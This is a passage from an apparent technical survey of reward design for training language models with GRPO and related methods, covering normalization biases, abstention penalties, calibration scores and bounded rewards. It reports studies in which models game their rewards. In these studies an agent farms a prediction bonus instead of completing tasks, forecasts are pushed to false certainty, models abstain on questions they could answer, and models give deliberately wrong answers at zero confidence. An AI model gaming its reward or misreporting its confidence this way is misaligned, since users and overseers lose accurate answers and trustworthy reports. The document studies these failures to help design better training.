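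Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue on these grounds in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that the length division matters little in GRPO, but they did not test this by removing the division. The balance also requires right and wrong answers to have similar lengths, and even then GRPO favours shorter answers among the right ones and longer answers among the wrong ones.

The balance fails in GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), a 2025 variant designed to make training more stable. GRPO and GSPO both limit how far an update can move the model's probabilities. GRPO applies the limit to single tokens, while GSPO applies it to whole answers and so excludes much more text from training. In common settings the limit is tighter for falling probabilities than for rising ones, so it excludes more wrong answers than right ones. If both wrong answers dropped out of the table, the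 short right answer would still get ten times as much per token as the long one, and the model would learn to write shorter answers.

This matches what Liu, Yin and colleagues found when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images and text. Its answers became longer under GRPO and much shorter under GSPO. Their correction, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's contribution by its length, which cancels the division. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, switching from GSPO to LUSPO raised the average answer length from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens and the average score on four mathematics tests from 37.3 to 41.3. The training problems also affected length, since answers did not shrink under GSPO when the researchers added harder mathematics problems.

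Removing the length division shortened answers in one experiment and lengthened them in another, depending on whether failures or successes had more influence on the updates.

The size of the effect also depends on how much lengths vary within a group. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO's division by length and found that training was unstable and wrong answers were much longer than right ones. Training was stable for a model that had already learned to write long solutions. Early in training, the standard deviation of the lengths of answers to the same problem was 110% of the mean in the first model and 45% in the second, so dividing by length made the weights more unequal in the first.

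Changing these divisions may have little visible effect in short runs. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) changed them one at a time in 80-step runs with a model of about a billion parameters. Standard GRPO reached an accuracy of 52.6%, and Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs. The average gain was smaller than the difference between the two Dr. GRPO runs.

### A lead of 0.02

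Suppose a judge gives seven answers a score of 0.90 and an eighth a score of 0.92. The mean is 0.9025 and the standard deviation is 0.0066, so the top answer's advantage is

(0.92 − 0.9025) / 0.0066 = 2.65

If seven answers fail with a score of 0 and one succeeds with a score of 1, the mean is 0.125, the standard deviation is 0.331, and the top answer's advantage is again 2.65. GRPO therefore gives a lead of 0.02 the same advantage as a lead of 1. If the judge gave the extra 0.02 for a cheerful closing line, training would reinforce that line as strongly as the only correct solution among eight. Without division by the standard deviation, the two advantages would be 0.0175 and 0.875, a ratio of one to fifty.

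*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) notes that when a group contains only two different rewards, the advantages depend only on how many answers received each reward. The weights in a rubric then don't affect the size of the advantages. If eight medical answers meet the same criteria, except that one also includes a safety disclaimer, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65 whether the disclaimer criterion has 1% of the total weight or 50%.

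Leads this small are common when most scores are near a ceiling or when a model's answers are very similar. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the problem in image generation, where reward models often give nearly identical scores to images from the same prompt. The paper links this "illusory advantage" to reward hacking, including over-saturated colours. To avoid this, it compares the images in pairs and uses each image's win rate as the reward.

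Dividing by the group's spread does less harm when differences in reward reflect real differences in quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true quality plus random error. If the answers are about equally good, most of the spread is error, and the division scales that error up to the size a real difference would have. Dropping the division improved the quality and variety of answers when the reward came from a learned model, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and free of error.

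Another repair keeps the division but reduces the influence of doubtful scores. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) assesses each answer in two ways and shrinks the advantages when the assessments are unreliable. With a rubric reward for medical reasoning, this raised an independent judge's quality scores and reduced overclaiming.

### A side reward whose weight cancels

Developers often add a side reward for something other than success, such as a short answer or the right format, and give it a small weight so that it doesn't compete with the main reward. If every answer in a group is wrong, only the side reward differs between answers, and *EFRame* (2025) points out that a wrong answer can then earn a positive advantage merely for being shorter. A small weight doesn't shrink this advantage. If the side reward is λ times some quantity s, an answer's lead over the group mean and the group's standard deviation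 are both proportional to λ, so λ cancels when GRPO divides the first by the second.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested this with agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. An agent received a reward of 10 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. At each step it also predicted what it would observe next, and received a bonus of 0.1 times the change in its accuracy since the previous step. Because the bonuses are differences, they add up to at most 0.1 over an attempt, or 1% of the reward for success. This resembles potential-based shaping, but the shaping theorem doesn't apply because the bonuses depend on the agent's own predictions.

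The table gives success rates for a 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over the last six checks during training:

| Side reward | Division by standard deviation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 49.5% |
| For predictions | yes | 1.0% |
| For predictions, groups with no success dropped | yes | 39.6% |
| Random, beyond the agent's control | yes | 23.4% |
| For predictions | no | 51.6% |
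| None | no | 52.6% |

With the prediction reward and the division, the agent ended up predicting its observations perfectly, using all 50 steps and never completing the task. Reducing the weight from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 still left success at 1% or less. The advantages in failed groups reached between 5 and 9, well above 2.65, because the program standardized up to 200 individual steps together instead of a handful of complete attempts. Most of these results come from single runs, but all eleven runs that kept both the prediction reward and the unmodified division in ALFWorld or the shopping simulation WebShop collapsed.

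The division can do damage by amplifying noise as well as by encouraging exploits. The random side reward varied as much as the prediction reward, but the agent couldn't exploit it because it had no way to raise it. Success still fell by about half, because the amplified noise distorted learning. When the agent could control the side reward, it learned the exploit and stopped succeeding altogether.

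### Forecasts pushed to the extremes

The division can also create an exploit when the original reward has none. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to estimate the probability that disturbing a gene would have a strong effect on cells. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which is a proper scoring rule.

Suppose such an effect occurs 80% of the time, and half the answers in a group say 80% while the other half say 95%. The table shows how far the 95% forecast comes out ahead:

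| Score | Effect occurs | No effect | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | +0.17 | −1.39 | −0.14 |
| After GRPO's division | +2 | −2 | +1.2 |

Under the logarithmic score, an overconfident forecast loses eight times as much when it is wrong as it gains when it is right, so the honest forecast has the better average. All the answers in a group face the same outcome, so GRPO divides the large loss by a large standard deviation and the small gain by a small one. Both become 2, and the more extreme forecast then has the better average whenever it favors the likelier outcome.

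In a simulation by Bereket and Leskovec, GRPO drove forecasts to the highest or lowest probability allowed. With the gene data, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. The share of forecasts on the right side of 50% was 67% with it and 68% without, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the exploit.

### Very easy and very hard problems

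When answers are scored only as right or wrong, there are no small judge preferences to amplify, but dividing by the group's standard deviation still changes how much each problem counts. Let p be the model's chance of solving a problem. In a large group, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(p(1 − p)), so a small improvement in p counts 1/√(p(1 − p)) times as much as it would without the division. Integrating this weight from 0 to p gives 2·arcsin√p. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) therefore describes GRPO as raising 2·arcsin√p and Dr. GRPO as raising p itself. It credits the large-group result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) had also shown that GRPO raises an increasing function of p.

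| Improvement in p | Gain under Dr. GRPO | Gain under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| From 5% to 10% | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| From 50% to 55% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| From 90% to 95% | 0.05 | 0.19 |

This distorts learning but is not an exploit, because a model can raise 2·arcsin√p on a problem only by solving it more often. It can still favour the wrong trade-off between problems. A model that improves from 5% to 10% on one problem and falls from 50% to 42% on another scores higher on GRPO's measure, although its average success rate drops from 27.5% to 26%.

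Dividing by group spread gives very easy and very hard problems larger advantages than evenly split ones, but only for the rarer kind of answer in each group. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, describes the effect without this restriction. For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick prove that the size of a group's update is its standard deviation under GRPO and the square of that under Dr. GRPO, multiplied in both cases by the same contrast between right and wrong answers. With one success in eight, these multipliers are 0.33 and 0.11; with four in eight, 0.50 and 0.25. An evenly split group has more influence under both methods, but its relative lead is smaller under GRPO.

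Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on real problems using an 8-billion-parameter model's solve rates on 215,608 mathematics problems. With very large groups, dividing by group spread would raise the share of training devoted to problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because small groups of answers to such problems are often all correct or all incorrect and then produce no update. About 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all incorrect. DAPO discards these groups and samples replacements.

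The extra weight may help with hard problems. In the same simulation, the solve rate on the hardest quarter of problems was 99% under GRPO and 88% under Dr. GRPO. Each simulated problem had its own adjustable probability, so learning one could not help or harm another, as it might in a language model. Part of the difference may come from GRPO's larger steps. The standard deviation of right-or-wrong rewards is at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every update.

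### What remains without the spread division

*DisCO* (2025) shows that Dr. GRPO still weights problems unequally, by p(1 − p), and calls this a remaining difficulty bias. Bay and Yearick derive the same factor but regard it as part of raising the plain success rate, so the disagreement is about what training should aim for.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies a different bias, which comes from subtracting the group mean. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a right answer should get an advantage of 0.95 and a wrong one −0.05. But a group of eight produces an update only if it contains both right and wrong answers, so its mean reward is at least 0.125. In these groups, the advantage averages 0.83 for a right answer and −0.145 for a wrong one. The paper proves that, in general, right answers to hard problems are rewarded too little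 and wrong answers to easy problems are penalized too little.

This is also a distortion, but it appears only if we leave out the unanimous groups. At a solve rate of 5%, about two thirds of groups of eight are entirely wrong, and their answers lose nothing. Averaged over all groups, a right answer gains 0.83 and a wrong one loses 0.044. Both are seven eighths of the proper amount, so a slightly higher learning rate would make up the difference.

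Even so, the fix that Yang, Chen and colleagues propose improved results on five mathematics benchmarks when they added it to GRPO and several variants. It uses the model's past success rates to give hard problems more weight and easy ones less. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives hard problems more weight than Dr. GRPO does, so the fix partly restores a weighting that Dr. GRPO removed as a bias.

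## Scoring guesses, abstentions and stated confidence

Many of the GRPO experiments gave 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, whether a mistake or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right therefore scores p on average if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so even a wild guess has a better expected score than abstaining.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that grading that gives no credit for abstaining is a major reason why models still state falsehoods with confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date is right about once in 365 tries, so if a correct answer is worth one point, guessing scores about 0.003 points on average, while abstaining scores zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine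 graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but admitting ignorance could still score lower than an answer with errors.

### The price of an error

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs λ points. Answering then earns p − (1 − p)λ on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). To put the threshold at a chosen probability t, the penalty must be

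λ = t / (1 − t)

The table shows what an answer is worth on average under different thresholds:

| Threshold t | Penalty | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.)

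Some school and university entrance exams have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues propose adding them to existing benchmarks and stating the threshold in every question. A single model can then adjust its answers and do well at every threshold. If the threshold is hidden, a model that guesses often does best under a small penalty and one that abstains often does best under a large penalty, so the ranking depends on the choice of penalty.

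Current models differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. This rate can also be gamed, since a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%.

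The firm's test, AA-Omniscience, also has a score that deducts a point for each error. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) note in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that at least 33 of the more than 36 leading models in its 2025 results scored below zero. Those models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

### Models that ignore the threshold

Stating a penalty in the prompt changes behaviour only if the model takes it into account. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts used an equivalent form of the rule, in which a correct answer earns 1, an error 0 and an abstention t. Some prompts also included a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of questions on which the models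 abstained:

| Rule in the prompt | Without the extra line | With the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| t = 0.5 | 24% | 93% |
| t = 0.75 | 20% | 91% |
| t = 0.9 | 19% | 92% |

The extra line greatly increased abstention, while raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 slightly reduced abstention. Without the line, one model made inconsistent choices on 40% of the questions, such as declining to answer at one threshold but answering at a stricter one. Anyone who saw only the 91% might have concluded that the models were following the rule.

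One possible explanation is that the models did not know how likely they were to be right, so Moon told them the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.04. Two larger models scored 0.46 and 0.31, but raising the threshold barely changed how often they abstained on their own answers.

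Larger commercial models respond to the threshold, but not enough. In a 2026 version of the work by Kalai and colleagues, which Moon summarizes, four leading models abstained more often as t rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored below a model that always abstains.

A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon took each model's own estimate that its answer was right, corrected the estimate using questions with known answers, and withheld the answer if the result was below t. The models then answered 46% of questions at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. The method worked less well when the correction came from different questions. When the correction was fitted to general trivia but applied to questions about more obscure subjects, the models answered too often at t = 0.75 and again scored below constant abstention.

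Training one of the models to follow the rule had mixed results. After training on examples at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, it answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a threshold not used in training, where it should have answered more. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions it answered at a threshold of 0.75 from 1% to over 90%.

### Learning to say nothing

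Using the penalty as a training reward changes a model's behaviour whether or not the model can interpret the rule. The most common version gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold for answering at 50%. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with this reward on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. In a run with 64 questions per batch, the model soon abstained on every question. Every response to a question then earned 0, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from.

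Gao and colleagues attribute the collapse to groups that contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers, which were especially common early in training. If seven of eight answers are wrong and one is an abstention, GRPO gives the abstention an advantage of 2.65, the same as it would give the only correct solution among eight. Abstaining is the best choice on a question the model can't answer, but the habit can spread to questions it could answer or learn to answer with more training.

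The next table shows the longer training runs, with results on Natural Questions as percentages. The last column subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which gives the average score under the +1/0/−1 rule:

| Model and reward | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | −16.6 |
| Llama, 1 or 0 | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 12.6 |
| Llama, +1/0/−1 | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 23.4 |
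| Llama, KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
| Qwen, untrained | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 | −21.5 |
| Qwen, 1 or 0 | 37.0 | 0.0 | 63.0 | −26.0 |
| Qwen, +1/0/−1 | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3 | 49.5 | 24.2 | 2.1 |

Under the 1-or-0 reward, both models stopped abstaining. With +1/0/−1, Llama abstained too often even by the standard of that reward, since the KARL version answered more questions and scored higher. Qwen abstained on 83% of questions and scored higher than its KARL version. Only about a third of the answers Qwen attempted before training were right, so a rule with a 50% threshold rewards it for abstaining often.

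Under KARL, abstaining earns −1, the same as a wrong answer, if any answer in the group is right, and +1 if none is. Suppose the other seven attempts in a group of eight all give an answer, each with probability p of being right. Abstaining earns +1 only if all seven are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)⁷, while answering earns +1 with probability p. Answering has the higher expected reward once p exceeds about 20%. KARL therefore lowers the threshold for answering, which fits the larger number of wrong answers in the table.

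Training also begins with a stage that uses the 1-or-0 reward for half the questions, so that the model learns more answers before it learns when to abstain. When Gao and colleagues used that reward for every question in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never resumed, because the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

### Why the KL penalty doesn't prevent it

A KL penalty seems like an obvious safeguard, since a model that normally answers would have to change a lot to become silent. Che and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail in this situation. Let s be the model's probability of answering a question, and let v = ln(s/(1 − s)) be the internal quantity that training adjusts. With the ordinary reward, the push on v for one question is

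s(1 − s) × [p − (1 − p)λ − β(v − v₀)]

where v₀ is the value of v in the base model and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The first two terms in the brackets are the expected score of answering, and the last is the pull back towards the base model. The factor s(1 − s) multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand tries. As the model falls silent, the reward for answering and the pull of the KL penalty therefore fade together.

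If each question had its own v, the model would still move towards answering the questions it could answer. But when questions share part of the mechanism that decides whether to answer, and answering everything would lose points on average, training on the hard questions makes the model abstain more on the easy ones too. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

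The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mix of easy and hard questions where answering everything lost points. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from almost 1 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When they made it answer these questions, it was still right at least 94% of the time. In a comparison run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the model kept answering the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps, answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps and then recovered. These experiments made the model choose between answering and refusing in its first token, so they don't show how quickly a model would collapse if it worded its own refusals.

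Dividing by group spread, as GRPO does, can also cancel the chosen penalty. If the model abstains in seven of a group's eight responses, the one answer has an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, regardless of the penalty λ. A penalty of 9 is meant to stop the model from answering unless it is 90% sure, but when answers are this rare, training encourages any answer with a better than even chance of being right. The language-model runs that collapsed did not use this division, so it did not cause their collapse.

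Training under the +1/0/−1 rule does not always cause collapse. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, used the rule to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 20 steps on 656 questions, and the model averaged 67% accuracy on a broad set of abstention tests. Che and colleagues suggest that successful runs may have used training questions on which answering everything did not lose points. If so, whether a model learns to abstain on everything can depend on how hard its training questions are.

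### Full marks for admitting ignorance

A reward can favour abstaining even more strongly. The all-or-nothing reward that Chen and colleagues used in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* gives admitting ignorance the same full point as a flawless answer. This is the rule that gives t for abstaining, with t set to 1. An answer scores p on average and an abstention scores 1, so the reward alone never favours giving an answer that might be wrong.

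The KL penalty does help here. Outputs with the same reward keep their relative frequencies from the base model under the best trade-off between reward and penalty. Right answers and abstentions receive the same reward, so the ratio between them stays the same. If the base model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, wrongly 69% and abstains 1%, removing the wrong answers leaves 97% right answers and 3% abstentions.

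This calculation assumes that training can teach the model which answer is right. On a new question, the model often can't identify the right answer, and abstaining is its only sure way to avoid a zero. Early stopping was a second safeguard. On short factual questions, Qwen3-8B's share of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, largely because it abstained more often. When the prompt required a best guess, the model was about as accurate as before, so it had not lost the knowledge.

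### Scoring a stated probability

A model can also answer every question and state how confident it is, leaving the user to decide which answers to accept. Training then needs a proper scoring rule, so that honest confidence pays best. With q for the stated probability, the two best-known examples, written so that higher is better, are:

| Score | If the answer is right | If the answer is wrong |
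|---|---|---|
| Brier | −(1 − q)² | −q² |
| Logarithmic | ln q | ln(1 − q) |

The expected Brier score is −p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². Its slope with respect to q is 2(p − q), so raising q improves the score until q reaches p and lowers it after that. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time scores −0.16 on average if it states 80%, and −0.20 if it states either 60% or 100%. The logarithmic score also has its maximum at q = p, but it penalizes false certainty much more severely. A single wrong answer given with 100% confidence scores minus infinity.

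Meteorologists can use these scores safely because they can't change the weather. A model answering a question chooses the answer as well as the probability, so it can make the outcome predictable by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong. With a stated confidence of 0, that answer earns 0, which is the highest possible score under both rules and more than an honest model that is right 80% of the time would earn.

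The obvious fix is to add a point for a correct answer. With honest confidence, the expected rewards become

correctness + Brier: p − p(1 − p) = p²

correctness + logarithm: p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

A deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 still earns 0. The Brier version always pays more than that when p is above zero, but the logarithmic version does so only when p is above about 0.65. Multiplying the Brier term by a weight w creates the same problem, because the expected reward p − wp(1 − p) is negative whenever p is below 1 − 1/w. The table compares the three rewards:

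| Chance of being right | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + 2 × Brier | Correctness + logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

A model that can solve a problem half the time would therefore earn more under the logarithmic version by writing nonsense and stating that the answer is certainly wrong. Both parts of the reward are sensible by themselves, but the exploit depends on their relative size.

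The Brier version is also closely connected to the penalties for wrong answers. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show how to build safe confidence rewards by combining the rule from Kalai and colleagues over many thresholds. A model that states confidence q counts as answering at every threshold below q and abstaining at every threshold above it. If each threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), a right answer scores a total of 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scores −q², exactly as they do under the reward for correctness plus Brier.

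### Better calibration at little cost

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proved in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that adding a Brier score to the reward for correctness encourages both the most accurate answer and honest confidence in it. They then used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions.

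They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. Training on correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37. A model that always stated 100% confidence would have the same error at that accuracy, since 1 − 0.63 = 0.37. With the Brier term, accuracy was 62.1% and calibration error 0.03. On mathematics problems, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

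Some of the improvement carried over to six datasets the model had not trained on. Its average calibration error on them was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training on correctness alone and 0.21 after training with the Brier term. The researchers also trained a second model to estimate the first one's confidence. It did almost as well on HotpotQA, with an error of 0.07, but its error on the other datasets was 0.24.

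This reward gives a model little incentive to improve on hard questions. The slope of p² is 2p, so if a model is right 5% of the time, a slight gain in accuracy raises its expected reward by only a tenth as much as it would under correctness alone. Che and colleagues therefore recommend giving more than one point for a right answer. In their experiments they gave two, using the same kind of mixture on which models trained to abstain had stopped answering. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions on which its confidence was high enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%. In these runs, they read the model's confidence from its internal state instead of asking the model to state it in words.

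### The search for deliberate mistakes

Damani and colleagues explained why the logarithmic version could reward wrong answers, but did not show a model learning to give them. Tan and colleagues looked for this exploit by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different rewards on four datasets. They did not divide by group spread, so any exploit had to come from the reward itself. The table shows accuracy, with some results split by difficulty:

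| Reward | HotpotQA | BigMath, hard | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 65.7% | 32.3% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 41.9% |
| Correctness + Brier | 65.0% | 31.2% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 39.8% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 65.1% | 31.9% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + logarithm | 64.7% | 27.5% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + 0.19 × logarithm | 65.4% | 31.4% | 62.7% | 20.9% | 42.6% |
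| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logarithm alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Without a reward for correctness, the model stopped giving right answers in every setting. When the correctness reward was too small, the results varied. On HotpotQA-Modified, where the researchers randomly removed two of the source paragraphs, the exploit affected hard questions more, as the formula predicts. Doubling the Brier term reduced accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The logarithmic version reduced accuracy further, which fits its higher threshold. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

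On DeepMath, the doubled Brier term lowered accuracy more than its formula should. The formula rewards giving up only on problems the model has less than an even chance of solving. When trained on correctness alone, the model solved about half of the easier DeepMath problems, probably some of them reliably, yet with the doubled Brier term its accuracy on these also fell to almost zero. This looks like the collapse into abstention that Che and colleagues describe, where the incentive on hard questions changes behaviour on easy ones too.

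The exploit barely appeared on ordinary HotpotQA or BigMath. HotpotQA, with an accuracy of about 65%, may have been too easy for the exploit to help. But the model solved only about a third of the hard BigMath problems, so giving up on many of them should have increased its reward. Perhaps it kept trying because most other BigMath problems were easier and training continued to reward real attempts. The model may also have rarely produced a deliberately wrong answer with low confidence, leaving training little to reinforce. Tan and colleagues leave open when the exploit appears in practice.

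Reducing the weight of the logarithmic term to 0.19 removed any sign of the exploit. At that weight, an honest answer has a negative expected reward only when its chance of being right is below about 1.3%, and such answers add little to accuracy.

A reward without this exploit can still train a model poorly. Another reward, which gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, never makes a deliberate mistake worthwhile. But the model trained on it solved only 29.2% of the hard DeepMath problems, compared with 41.9% after training on correctness alone. At a 40% chance of success, a small gain in accuracy raises the expected reward about half as much as it would under correctness alone, which may have slowed learning.

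### A floor under the logarithm

The logarithmic score is minus infinity when a model gives a probability of zero to something that then happens. Programmers often prevent this by setting a floor. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who trained a model to search the news and forecast events, describe a floor that raises the probability of the actual outcome to 0.001 if the model put it lower. They prove that the score is then no longer proper.

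Suppose an event has a 99.8% chance of happening. An honest forecast has an expected score of

0.998 × ln 0.998 + 0.002 × ln 0.002 = −0.0144

A forecast of 100% earns ln 1 = 0 if the event happens. If it doesn't, the floor limits the loss to ln 0.001, or −6.9. The expected score is

0.998 × 0 + 0.002 × ln 0.001 = −0.0138

The false claim of certainty scores slightly better. Ye and colleagues prove this for doubts smaller than the floor, and the same arithmetic extends it to doubts of up to about e times the floor. With a floor of 0.001, claiming certainty scores better whenever the doubt is below about 0.0027. At a doubt of 1%, the honest report scores better, with an expected score of −0.056 compared with −0.069 for claiming certainty.

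The difference in score is tiny, but a forecaster of rare disasters who followed this incentive would report a risk of one in 500 as zero. In their main experiments, Ye and colleagues used the Brier score, which needs no floor because its largest possible loss is finite. For a yes-or-no question, adding a matching ceiling also fixes the logarithmic score. If the program treats every probability above 0.999 as 0.999, a claim of certainty in the example scores −0.0148, and the honest forecast once again scores higher.

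## Rewards with a ceiling

The Brier score limits how much a forecaster can gain or lose on one question, but a reward model trained on people's choices typically has no top score. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the scores r_A and r_B of two answers imply that people prefer A with probability

P = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. If B is a fixed reference answer, raising A's lead over it from 0 to 2 increases the probability by 0.38, but going from 4 to 6 adds only 0.016. A policy trained on the raw score gains two points in both cases, so if the reward model overvalues some feature, such as bulleted lists, the policy can keep raising its reward by adding more of it. With the sigmoid as the reward, a policy with a lead of 4 has less than 0.02 left to gain. The sigmoid levels off gradually, unlike BLEU's clipped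 word counts, which stop increasing abruptly when they reach their limit.

### Two properties at once

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed the logarithm of the sigmoid as the reward:

reward = ln σ(r − r_ref)

Here r_ref is the score of a reference answer that counts as good enough for that prompt. The reward has a ceiling of 0 but no floor. Well below the reference, it rises almost linearly with the score, so a poor answer gains about one point of reward for each point its score improves.

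Suppose people would prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With a KL coefficient of 1, ideal training on raw scores would multiply the base model's ratio of the second answer's probability to the first's by ten. Training on the log-sigmoid would multiply it by only 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such answers apart.

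The curve also changes how two rewards trade off, for example one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The table gives each answer's lead over the reference on the two properties:

| Leads | Sum of raw leads | Sum of sigmoids | Sum of log-sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 0 | 6 | 1.50 | −0.70 |
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 1.91 | −0.10 |
| 6 and −6 | 0 | 1.00 | −6.00 |
| −1 and −1 | −2 | 0.54 | −2.63 |

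Both curves score the balanced answer higher in the first two rows, which have the same raw total, but they differ on the last two. The sigmoid is flat at the bottom as well as the top, so a policy can give up on one property and lose little reward, whereas under the log-sigmoid it would lose a lot. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sum is the logarithm of the chance that an answer is good in both respects, if the two judgments are independent.

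Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with KL penalties of different strengths. For helpfulness, the reference was the 85th percentile of the base model's scores, and for harmlessness it was a stock refusal. At every distance from the base model, the log-sigmoid produced a higher win rate than the raw score, according to two judges not used in training. It also led to fewer answers in list form and fewer that told the user to see a doctor, therapist or lawyer.

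When Wang and colleagues combined the two rewards, using log-sigmoids worked better than the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores. This was true even when the trained model stayed close to the base model. There is little reward hacking at that point, so they attribute that part of the gain to balance between the two rewards.

Without a reference, the log-sigmoid did worse than the raw score. Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between answers to the same prompt, so a score of zero can mean something different for each prompt. If the reference is too low, the reward levels off while the answers are still poor. If it is too high, the transformation has hardly any effect.

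### Bounded and unbounded rewards

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several such transformations in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* and concluded that a reward should be bounded and should rise quickly at first, then level off. They propose the sigmoid σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reward for reference answers from the model before this training. The policy therefore starts near the steepest part of the curve.

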